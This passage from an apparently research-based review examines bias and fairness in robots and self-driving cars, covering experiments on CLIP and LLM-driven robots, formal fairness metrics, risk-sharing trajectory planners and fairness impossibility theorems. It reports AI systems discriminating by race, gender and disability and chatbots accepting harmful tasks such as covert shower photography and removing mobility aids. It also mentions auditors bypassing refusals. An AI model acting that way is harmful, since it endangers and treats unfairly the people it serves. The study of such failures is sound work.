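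A real car may never act on such an answer. In Waymo's design, for example, a vision-language model helps with rare scenes and a separate layer checks the proposed path. An engineer can also write a fixed rule to give way to anyone at a marked crossing, which would remove discretion much like Kahn's beacons. The tests therefore show a risk in using these models to decide when to yield, but do not measure how often any car on the road discriminates.

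Using general-purpose models only in rare scenes would still leave some people at risk, because they move in ways that designers rarely anticipate. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, mention near misses involving a wheelchair user who travels backwards by pushing with their feet.

### Robots that act on faces and labels

In their main experiment, Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm. Its software used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, to work out which object a command referred to. In each trial the researchers placed two blocks on a table, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, and gave a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They used 62 commands and ran about 1.3 million trials. The people in the photographs had classified their own race and sex, so the results do not depend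 on an annotator's guess.

Across all commands, the robot put men's faces in the box in about 50% of runs and women's in about 40%. The largest gap, 11.7 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. The researchers count any statistically significant difference as a "malignant stereotype". With 1.3 million trials, even very small differences can meet that definition, but a gap of nearly 12 points is large enough to matter.

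Overall gaps might arise because CLIP is worse at recognising some faces as people. To look for stereotypes, the researchers compared the robot's choices across commands, adjusting for how often it chose white men's faces for each command. The robot picked Black men's faces about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men's faces about 10% more often for "janitor". It picked women of every ethnicity less often for "doctor". The photographs were the same for every command, so poor recognition alone cannot explain why the robot's choices changed with the word.

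In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) used written labels instead of faces. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B choices that a service robot might have to make, such as how far to stand from a person or whom to ask for help. The models assigned a probability to each permitted option, and the researchers assumed that the robot would take the most probable one.

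GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task. Mistral selected an expression of disgust for a robot to show to Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. GPT-3.5 also assigned low trust to people labelled "gypsy" but not to those labelled "Romani", although both words refer to the same group.

Two tasks show the difference between relevant and irrelevant uses of a trait. GPT-3.5 strongly favored a nondisabled person for carrying a heavy box, whatever the other person's disability. This might be sensible for some wheelchair users, but not for someone who is deaf. It also favored a nondisabled person for cooking dinner, although most of the listed disabilities give even less reason to assume that someone cannot help with that.

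These were text completions with the labels already in place, and no robot carried them out. A real robot would have to obtain the labels, for instance by asking people or guessing from a camera image, and could get them wrong.

### Requests with no right answer

For some requests, treating groups equally does not solve the problem. If the robot arm had picked Black and white men equally often as the "criminal", every choice would still have been baseless. A face does not show whether someone has committed a crime, so the only acceptable output is a refusal.

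Hundt and colleagues therefore measured how often the robot left both blocks alone for a whole trial when a command required such a judgement. It did so 33% of the time, whereas a robot with its emergency stop engaged would do so 100% of the time. Even when the robot left the blocks alone, it was probably not refusing in the ordinary sense, since the researchers knew of no existing method for recognising and refusing harmful instructions.

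A robot that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test that counts only refusals, so a useful test must also include requests that the robot should carry out. Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots available in December 2023 31 harmful tasks, along with harmless ones such as making coffee. HuggingChat rated ten of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. HuggingChat and ChatGPT were also the only two that never refused a harmless task.

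One task was to direct people entering a secure building into separate lines, depending on whether they were criminals. Every chatbot except Copilot rated it feasible in at least one version of the test. All four chatbots accepted a task that involved taking mobility aids away from their users, with no mention of permission.

Screening requests for forbidden words would miss many of these cases. All four chatbots rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat agreed to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Context matters too, because an instruction to show someone a photograph and ask for $200 to keep everything "safe" could be blackmail in an office or part of an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

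Asking the chatbots to judge acceptability as well as difficulty reduced the share of wrong decisions from roughly a fifth to an eighth. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact figures could change if the test were repeated. They called a system unsafe after a single dangerous failure, as engineers might with a critical aircraft part. That standard makes sense for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but it does not measure how often the robot would fail in use.

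Refusing is also simpler for a robot arm than for a car, because the arm can stay still, while a car at 30 mph has to respond to the pedestrian ahead. The car's system should refuse only to judge who the person is, and should brake as it would for anyone else.

### Newer models

More recent models still respond to demographic cues. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) devised a paired test for images. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, changing the apparent race and gender of the face while keeping the clothes, pose and background. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

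The models tended to choose women when asked which of two people a user would feel more comfortable approaching, and men when asked who appeared to earn more. The researchers discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The reported preferences therefore leave out the refusals, which are arguably the right response to a question about whose face looks safer.

A similar test on street scenes would not rely on a model's own predictions, unlike the self-consistency test. It would need to change more than the face, because a distant pedestrian's face may cover only a few pixels.

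Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 on everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model played characters of different races, genders and political views, and the researchers collected 506 scenarios in which its choices differed significantly between groups. They searched for such scenarios and retried those that showed no difference, so the number does not indicate how common the problem is. The model was also choosing on behalf of a character rather than deciding how to treat someone else. Still, the result shows that a 2026 model can change its decisions because of a demographic label.

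### Hiding traits from the model

If a label changes a decision it should not affect, an obvious remedy is to remove the label. This is easiest in systems where one model describes the scene in words and another decides what to do, because software between them can replace "the woman" with "the pedestrian". Such filtering is needed because models can mention gender unprompted, as the one that wrote the FairYield descriptions did 258 times in 3,346 scenes.

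Users can also label people in their requests. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot sent to take an order from "the Chinese customer". *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to choose among several routes. The model can choose unfairly if the request includes a person's age and ethnicity.

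Yoldas and colleagues found that models tended to stop more often when they had no demographic information, which suggests that filtering out that information could help. But the researchers did not test a filter, and Mistral stopped less often when the text omitted gender. Filtering is also harder with images, where clothing or surroundings may hint at a trait even if software blurs the face.

Removing a trait can be dangerous when the trait affects what a person needs. Suppose a crossing is 9 metres wide. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds to cross it, and someone using a walking frame at 0.8 metres per second takes more than 11. If a filter deletes the walking frame and the system assumes an average pace, it will expect the road to be clear almost 4 seconds too early.

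Engineers can often avoid this by giving the model the relevant measurement, such as walking speed, instead of the person's group. But a child standing at the kerb has no walking speed yet, and the car needs to account for a white cane before its owner moves, because that person may not see the car. In these cases, a designer could let a person's traits make the car more cautious, but never less. The car would give way to everyone who is about to cross and leave extra room for a child.

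That rule works less well when one person's gain is another's loss, as when a rescue robot must move some people down its list to move others up. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to white and nondisabled people. The researchers regard this as mostly positive, since disasters often hit other groups harder. Disability may well affect whether someone can escape unaided, but race is a poor substitute for finding out who is trapped or injured.

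Hiding traits can also make bias harder to detect. GPT-4o refused to guess the pedestrians' demographic traits, so Yoldas and colleagues could not include it in the self-consistency test. They suggest auditors may need to bypass such protections. Testers could instead label the people in their test images themselves and withhold those labels from the model that makes the decision.

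## What each definition of fairness asks of a machine

Anyone who compares how often a self-driving car fails to detect children and adults has already chosen a definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed many definitions, mostly for decisions about loans, jobs or criminal justice, and the same machine can satisfy one and fail another.

Imagine software that watches people a car has already detected at the kerb and flags those it expects to step into the road. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 adults and 200 children (the numbers are invented):

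| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| People who step out | 200 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 64 |
| People who stay | 800 | 120 |
| Of these, flagged | 45 | 16 |
| Share of the group flagged | 22.5% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

In the formulas below, A is the person's group. Y is 1 if the person steps out and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the software flags them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = child) is the probability that the software flags a person, given that the person is a child.

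### Comparing rates between groups

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires the software to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = child) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = adult)

The software flags 40% of children and 22.5% of adults, so it fails parity. But a perfect predictor would fail too, because 40% of these children step out and only 20% of the adults do. Hardt, Price and Srebro make this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and add that parity can hold while the software picks the wrong people. If it flagged exactly the 20% of adults who step out and a random 20% of children, it would achieve parity but miss about four in five of the children who step out.

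They propose *equal opportunity* instead, which looks only at people who really step out:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = child) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = adult)

This amounts to equal miss rates. The software fails here as well, at 20% for children and 10% for adults.

*Equalised odds*, from the same paper, also requires equal false alarm rates across groups for people who stay put (Y = 0). This matters less for a car than for a lender, because when a car slows needlessly, the delay falls on its passengers and a child who stays on the kerb loses nothing. It matters more for a security robot that stops people it suspects, since a false alarm harms the person stopped. Equalised odds does not guarantee that the software works well, because a program that flags everyone, or no one, satisfies it.

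*Predictive parity* requires equal precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes it in this form:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = child) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = adult)

The software passes because 80% of the people it flags in each group do step out. A planner can therefore give a flag the same weight for a child as for an adult. But precision does not count the 16 endangered children who stepped out without being flagged. Chouldechova also proves that when base rates differ, equal precision rules out equalised odds except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

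### Scores as well as flags

Most predictors produce a score, S, before they flag anyone. *Calibration* requires a given score to go with the same likelihood of stepping out in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = child) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = adult), for every score s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which both sides must also equal s. For example, 30% of the children who score 0.3 should step out. An evaluator can test this by counting how many of the people who scored about 0.3 stepped out. If 30% of the adults did but 50% of the children did, the car has been underestimating the danger to children. A car needs the stricter version if its planner uses the score as a probability, because a score that is wrong by the same amount for everyone passes Chouldechova's version.

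A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the software flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and the only such scores are 0.6 and 0.9. If 80 of 100 flagged adults scored 0.6 and the other 20 scored 0.9, about 66 will step out (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.9). If the proportions are reversed for children, about 84 of 100 will. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct for a child than for an adult, even though a given score implies the same probability for both.

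Kleinberg and colleagues also define balance for the positive class, which requires people who actually step out to have the same average score in each group. Checking this can reveal a weakness that miss rates don't show, such as when wheelchair users' scores are above the threshold on a dry day but would fall below it in rain.

### Comparing individuals

Equal rates for two groups can coexist with very unequal treatment of two people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define *individual fairness* as treating similar people similarly:

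D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different persons x and y are for the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Suppose two people are waiting at the same kerb, equally close to the road and able to move equally quickly, and d is 0.05. If the car gives way to one of them 95% of the time, it must give way to the other at least 90% of the time.

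The hard part is agreeing on d. It has to specify, for instance, whether a person with a white cane is similar to a person looking at a phone. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it.

Fixed thresholds are also a problem. If a car gives way to anyone within a metre of the road, a person at 0.99 metres always gets priority and a person at 1.01 metres never does, although d between them is almost zero. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by randomising decisions, but few people would want a car to decide at random whether to brake. It seems better to apply the condition to something that varies smoothly, such as the car's passing speed.

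*Counterfactual fairness*, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where their group is different:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is what the system observes, and Ŷ(A←b) is the decision it would make if the person belonged to group b. To calculate that decision, an analyst first uses X to estimate unobserved background factors, such as how much of a hurry the person is in. The analyst then changes the group and recalculates everything the group affects, including the decision. This requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations for what causes what, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

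Yoldas and colleagues ran a practical approximation of this test when they changed one phrase in a scene description and left the rest alone. Their approximation leaves out a trait's other effects. For example, a person who needs a walking frame also walks more slowly, so the full definition requires changing the walking speed too.

A car that allows extra time for someone with a walking frame violates counterfactual fairness with respect to disability. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the trait does not affect, but this would exclude walking speed and endanger the slower person. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some causal paths, and a car probably needs one of these. Disability would be allowed to influence the decision through walking speed, but not through generalizations the model has learned about disabled people.

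### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can make error rates equal by making the software worse for the group it serves best. *Worst-group fairness*, also called minimax fairness, gives no credit for that. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, build on earlier work by Martinez and colleagues and choose the model h that achieves

min over h of [ max over k of εₖ(h) ]

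where εₖ(h) is the model's error rate for group k. In words, find each model's worst group error, then choose the model for which that number is lowest.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* compares eight pedestrian detectors, and which one is fairest depends on the definition. CSP is the fairest by equal opportunity because it has the smallest gap in miss rates between children and adults, even though it misses half of the children. Under worst-group fairness, the best choice is Faster R-CNN, which has the lowest miss rate for children.

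Diana and colleagues give a general argument for the second buyer. Suppose some model has the same error rate, g, for every group. The minimax model is the one with the lowest error rate for its worst-off group, so that rate can't be above g. No group therefore does worse under the minimax model than under the equal one, and some may do better.

If the rule is applied only to miss rates, a model can satisfy it trivially by flagging everything. Diana and colleagues therefore also use a version that minimises overall error while keeping each group's error at or below a ceiling γ, written εₖ(h) ≤ γ. A carmaker could, for example, require a miss rate of at most 5% for every age group, then look for the model with the fewest errors overall.

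The groups may overlap, so the same ceiling can apply to women, wheelchair users and women who use wheelchairs. ISO/IEC warns that a system can be unbiased by gender and by race and still be biased against a particular combination of gender and race. Yoldas and colleagues combined gender and disability in 56 versions of each scene, for a total of 176,792 scenarios. In real images, though, each additional combination leaves fewer people per group, and a small group can have the worst result by chance. Training for the worst group has a similar weakness. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that large networks can do well on every group's training examples and still do badly on new cases from the worst group, unless developers keep them from fitting the training data too closely.

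ISO/IEC's technical report on bias gives formulas for equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. Predictive equality means equal false alarm rates and is easy to confuse with predictive parity. The report also names minimax fairness and Pareto fairness (under which no group can do better without another doing worse) but defines neither. Its chapter on assessing bias has no entry for predictive parity, calibration, individual fairness or counterfactual fairness. A carmaker that treated the list as complete could skip calibration, which is arguably the property a planner depends on most.

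### The task limits the choice

Fewer fairness metrics apply to a pedestrian detector than to a crossing predictor, because a false alarm, such as a lamp post mistaken for a person, belongs to no group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore consider metrics inapplicable to pedestrian detection if they need group labels for false alarms. Li et al. also leave out false alarms, but because of how they labelled their data. They labelled pedestrians only if they were mostly unobstructed and at least 50 pixels tall, so a detection box that matched no label might still contain a real person.

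Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration across groups have no direct meaning without false-alarm figures for each group. Demographic parity is equivalent to equal opportunity here because every labelled case is a real person (Y is always 1), so the share of a group that the software detects is also the share of real people it detects. Li et al. therefore got identical values for the two measures and reported only one. The remaining options are to compare miss rates between groups or against a maximum allowed rate, and to run paired tests in which only one trait changes.

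A detector that labels its boxes "adult" or "child" partly avoids this problem, because each false alarm then carries a label and a tester can calculate the precision of the "child" label. But that precision measures how reliable the label is, not how well the car detects children.

Every definition of fairness can be applied to predicting who will cross, because false alarms in this task involve people. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), a recent example, uses about half a second of footage to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. It was tested on JAAD and PIE, the two most widely used collections of dashboard-camera footage for this task.

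However, these definitions can only be applied to data with the right labels. According to *Learning Trajectory-Conditioned Relations to Predict Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2023), JAAD contains 686 pedestrians who cross and 2,100 who do not. *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports that 686 of JAAD's pedestrians have labels for traits such as age and gender. These are probably the same 686 people. If so, JAAD can be used to compare miss rates between groups but not false alarm rates, because few or none of the people who do not cross are labelled. PIE is more suitable because its labels for age (child, young, adult or senior) and gender also cover people who do not cross, although all of its footage comes from Toronto in clear weather.

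### Deciding where robotaxis go

Demographic parity makes more sense when a machine distributes a service. Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each. People in the richer one request 1,000 robotaxi rides a day and people in the poorer one request 200. If the company serves 90% of requests in both, the service is equal per request, but the richer district gets 9 rides a day per 100 residents and the poorer one gets 1.8.

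The first measure resembles equal opportunity, with Y = 1 for anyone who asks for a ride. It does not count people who have stopped asking. *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (2024) describes how dispatch software sends empty cars to areas where it predicts high demand, which worsens service elsewhere and discourages residents there from using it. If the software also underestimates demand in poorer districts, it sends them even fewer cars. Demographic parity is useful here because it does not depend on a demand figure that poor service has already lowered.

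A fair system may need to give some people more than an equal share. *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) contrasts horizontal equity, which spreads infrastructure evenly, with vertical equity, which gives more to people with fewer alternatives. It also cites evidence that people in disadvantaged areas can get worse service even with stations nearby, because of prices or poor digital access. Ride counts also don't show how driverless taxis affect other services. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) warns that the taxis may compete with public transport and make it worse for the low-income passengers who depend on it.

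### One point apart, or twice as many

After choosing a definition, an evaluator still has to decide how to express a gap. Suppose a detector misses 1% of adults and 2% of children. The gap is one percentage point, yet the detector misses children twice as often. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts misses or detections, because detection rates of 98% and 99% give a ratio of 0.99. The lower two rows of the table use the miss rates from Li et al.:

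| | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio of misses | Ratio of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points | 1.8 | 0.74 |

Faster R-CNN is about as unequal as the average detector when measured by the difference in detection rates. It is much more unequal than average when measured by the ratio of miss rates, and slightly less unequal when measured by the ratio of detection rates. *RESFL* (2025), which describes a privacy-preserving way to train detectors, reports both the ratio and the difference of detection rates. Auditors who apply the four-fifths rule from US employment law also compare rates of favourable outcomes as a ratio.

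The difference between two groups' miss rates is better for estimating harm. In a million encounters with each group, a gap of one percentage point means 10,000 more missed children than missed adults, whether the rates are 1% and 2% or 40% and 41%. The ratio of miss rates better shows how much more dangerous the machine is for one group, and it still reveals a disparity when detectors improve and both rates become small. The ratio of detection rates is a poor choice for a safety system, because it approaches 1 as misses become rare, even if nearly all the remaining misses are children.

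Khoshkdahan and colleagues add Cohen's h, an effect size that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Cohen's h, a measure of effect size, is about 0.08 for miss rates of 2% and 1%, and about 0.02 for 41% and 40%. It is used because, with more than 100,000 pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. An evaluator should publish both miss rates, because no single summary replaces them.

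ISO/IEC suggests fixing the allowable margin, delta, before testing. The invented detector would pass with a delta of two percentage points, but would fail under a rule that no group may be missed more than 1.25 times as often as another.

### Spreading physical risk among road users

A car can detect everyone and predict their movements equally well, and still have to choose whom to endanger. For example, if it moves away from a cyclist, it gets closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this choice explicit.

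The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, from 0 to 1. The harm model comes from US crash records and is based on the chance of serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

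where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two paths. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The formula therefore accounts for how much more a collision hurts the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and sex, in line with ethics committees' recommendations. But an older person is more likely to suffer a serious injury at the same speed, so the model probably underestimates the risk to older people.

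The planner then sets aside any path on which a risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless no better path exists. It ranks the remaining paths by cost, which covers risk, comfort and travel time. If no path meets the requirements, only risk counts. The risk cost is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. (The preprint prints J_B again in the last term, but its text makes clear that J_R is meant.) The terms are:

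- J_B, the Bayes principle: the average risk across all road users.
- J_E, the equality principle: the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility principle: the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for it, from 0 up to but not including 1.

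Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist. It can pass close, with a 0.2% chance of hitting the cyclist (harm 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.01 to the car's passenger). Or it can pass wide, with a 0.3% chance of hitting a slow oncoming car (harm 0.2 to its driver and 0.2 to the passenger). These invented figures give the following results, with risks in units of 1 in 10,000:

| | Pass close | Pass wide |
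|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.2 | 6 |
| Cyclist's risk | 10 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 6 |
| Bayes: average risk | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Equality: average difference | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Maximin: greatest harm | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The Bayes principle favours passing close because the total risk is lower. Equality and maximin favour passing wide, which lowers the cyclist's risk. With a maximum acceptable risk of 8 in 10,000, the planner would rule out the close pass before comparing the remaining options. With a maximum of 5 in 10,000, it would rule out both passes and stay behind the cyclist.

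Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. On the close pass, the maximin term is 0.5 when γ is 1, while the Bayes term is 0.00034, so maximin would dominate the decision. When γ is 10, the maximin term falls to about 0.001, which is comparable to the Bayes term. Because γ affects how much each principle influences the decision, choosing it is as much an ethical choice as a technical one.

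Responsibility can change the result in either direction. The planner assigns some responsibility to anyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road. If r is 0.2 for both cars, the average on the wide pass falls to 3.2, below the 3.4 for the close pass, and the Bayes term no longer favours endangering the cyclist. But if the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and r is 0.5 for them, the close pass falls to 1.7 and becomes the cheaper option again. (These figures divide J_R by the number of road users, as the planner does for J_B. The printed formula omits this step. With three road users and r at 0.5, the car would then gain from increasing the cyclist's risk, which the text says must never happen.)

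Under this principle, the car would give less weight to the safety of someone like the woman in Tempe, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. A child who runs into the road breaks the same rule as an adult, so a planner that ignores age would give the child's safety less weight too. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

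Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" version that protects only its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical version shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, reducing their risk by more than it raised the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still carried more risk than the car. There were few simulated crashes, and in those, total harm to other road users was similar for the two versions. The simulation did not test the responsibility principle, since the other road users did not react to the car. The weights were only examples, and the researchers leave the real values to public debate.

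*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the Bayes, equality and maximin terms in a later driving system. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports criticism that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict, as they do over the cyclist. Equality is the weakest on its own, because it prefers a path that gives everyone a risk of 10 to a path that gives one person a risk of 2 and everyone else zero.

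None of the terms accounts for who benefits from a risk, either. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that pedestrians should not bear risk from a robotaxi service that brings them no benefit. By that standard, the passenger's risk of 6 in 10,000 on the wide pass is easier to justify than the cyclist's risk of 10 in 10,000 on the close pass, because only the passenger gains from overtaking.

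The planner also spreads risk only among the road users it has detected. If the car fails to detect the cyclist, the close pass appears to carry no risk for anyone and ranks best under every principle.

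## When definitions of fairness conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said that a program called COMPAS was racially biased. COMPAS scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and US courts use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. As Hellman (2020) explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Northpointe compared how often defendants with the same score reoffended, while ProPublica compared the scores of defendants with the same outcome.

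Both had a point. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 of the defendants and found similar precision for the two groups but very different false alarm rates. She also showed that equal precision made some difference of this kind unavoidable, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The same arithmetic applies to software that predicts which pedestrians will step into the road.

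### Why the rates cannot all match

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for scores between 0 and 1. The scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who step out must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of people who stay. They proved that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

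The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose 40% of children at the kerb step out and 20% of adults do. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of those who step out and x the average score of those who stay. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

For children this gives x = 0.67(1 − y), and for adults x = 0.25(1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. Both equations then hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many values would fit.

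Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the conflict with equalised odds remains even when calibration is replaced by a weaker condition. This condition requires the gap between the groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates.

Chouldechova's theorem concerns flags instead of scores. If base rates differ and the software makes mistakes, equal precision is incompatible with equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates. It follows from counting N people at the kerb:

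- Np of them step out, and the software flags Np(1 − FNR), where FNR is the miss rate.
- For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV is the precision. At 80% precision, that is one false flag for every four correct ones.
- The number of false flags is therefore Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
- N(1 − p) people stay. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false alarm rate, FPR.

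FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ, and it must differ when the base rates do. Here are invented figures for 1,000 children and 1,000 adults, with a 10% miss rate and 80% precision for both:

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| People who step out | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 360 | 180 |
| People who stay | 600 | 800 |
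| Of these, flagged | 90 | 45 |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 5.6% |

### What each choice means on the road

A developer can make any two of the three rates equal and must then accept a difference in the third. If the adults' figures stay as they are (10% missed, 5.6% false alarms, 80% precision), the options for children are:

| Rates made equal | Children's miss rate | Children's false alarm rate | Children's precision |
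|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and precision | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Misses and false alarms | 10% | 5.6% | 91% |
| False alarms and precision | 66% | 5.6% | 80% |

When misses and precision are equal for both groups, the car slows needlessly for 90 children and 45 adults, which delays passengers and may force the driver behind to brake.

Lowering the false alarm rate for children to match the rate for adults would make rides more comfortable for passengers, but raising the threshold to do it would also make the system miss more children who step out. To cut false alarms for children from 90 to 34 without adding misses, the developer needs a predictor that is better at telling which children will step out. Even then, a flagged child would be more likely to step out than a flagged adult, so a planner that gave every flag a probability of 80% would underestimate the danger to children. It would be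 easier to equalize the rates by raising the adults' false alarm rate to 15%, but that would add 75 needless slowdowns without protecting anyone.

A version with equal false alarms and precision would fail to flag 265 of the 400 children who step out. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as fair on two of the three metrics. For a car, unequal false alarms are the least harmful of the three differences.

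### How far the premises hold

The conflict is small when base rates are close. If 22% of children stepped out instead of 40%, their false alarm rate would be 6.3%, compared with 5.6% for adults.

Base rates also depend on whom the evaluator counts. Suppose the test also included 600 children sitting on a school wall, none of whom step out or are flagged. The children's base rate would fall from 40% to 25% and their false alarm rate from 15% to 7.5%, with no change to the software. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same effect in the courts. If police arrested many more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and judges then released them, the false alarm rate for Black defendants would fall, even though the policy had arguably harmed Black people.

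Pedestrians may also adapt as they learn how the cars behave. If cars reliably slow for children, more children may step into the road. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews research on rules that people respond to in this way. It describes a result by Jung and colleagues in which the rule that best encourages compliance also gives groups equal error rates, provided that the evidence about people has the same distribution in each group. That condition probably does not hold for children and adults seen through a camera.

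Better prediction shrinks the differences too. With a 1% miss rate and 99% precision, the false alarm rates would be 0.67% for children and 0.25% for adults, less than half a percentage point apart. The ratio between them would still be 2.7, because it depends only on the base rates. An auditor who compares ratios, as *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) does in its impossibility results, would see no improvement.

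Exact equality is the easiest premise to give up. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on a set of scores' combined departure from calibration and equal class averages. The limit is proportional to the gap in base rates multiplied by the average error of the scores, so halving either one halves the limit.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of miss rate, false alarm rate and precision that were arithmetically possible for two groups. When they allowed each rate to differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many possible combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They found more when base rates were near 50% and when precision was high.

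The kerb example shows why higher precision helps. If the miss rate stays at 10% but precision rises to 90% for both groups, the false alarm rates become 6.7% for children and 2.5% for adults. The groups are then within 5 points of each other on all three rates, even though their base rates are 40% and 20%.

Bell and colleagues also looked for suitable selections of people in five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and other subjects, and usually found some. But no selection worked for Ukrainian pupils taking a German exam, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns. None worked for boys and girls in another exam either, although their base rates were only 6 points apart. The search also used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows only that a fair selection exists. That is a much weaker result than showing that a model could find one among new people.

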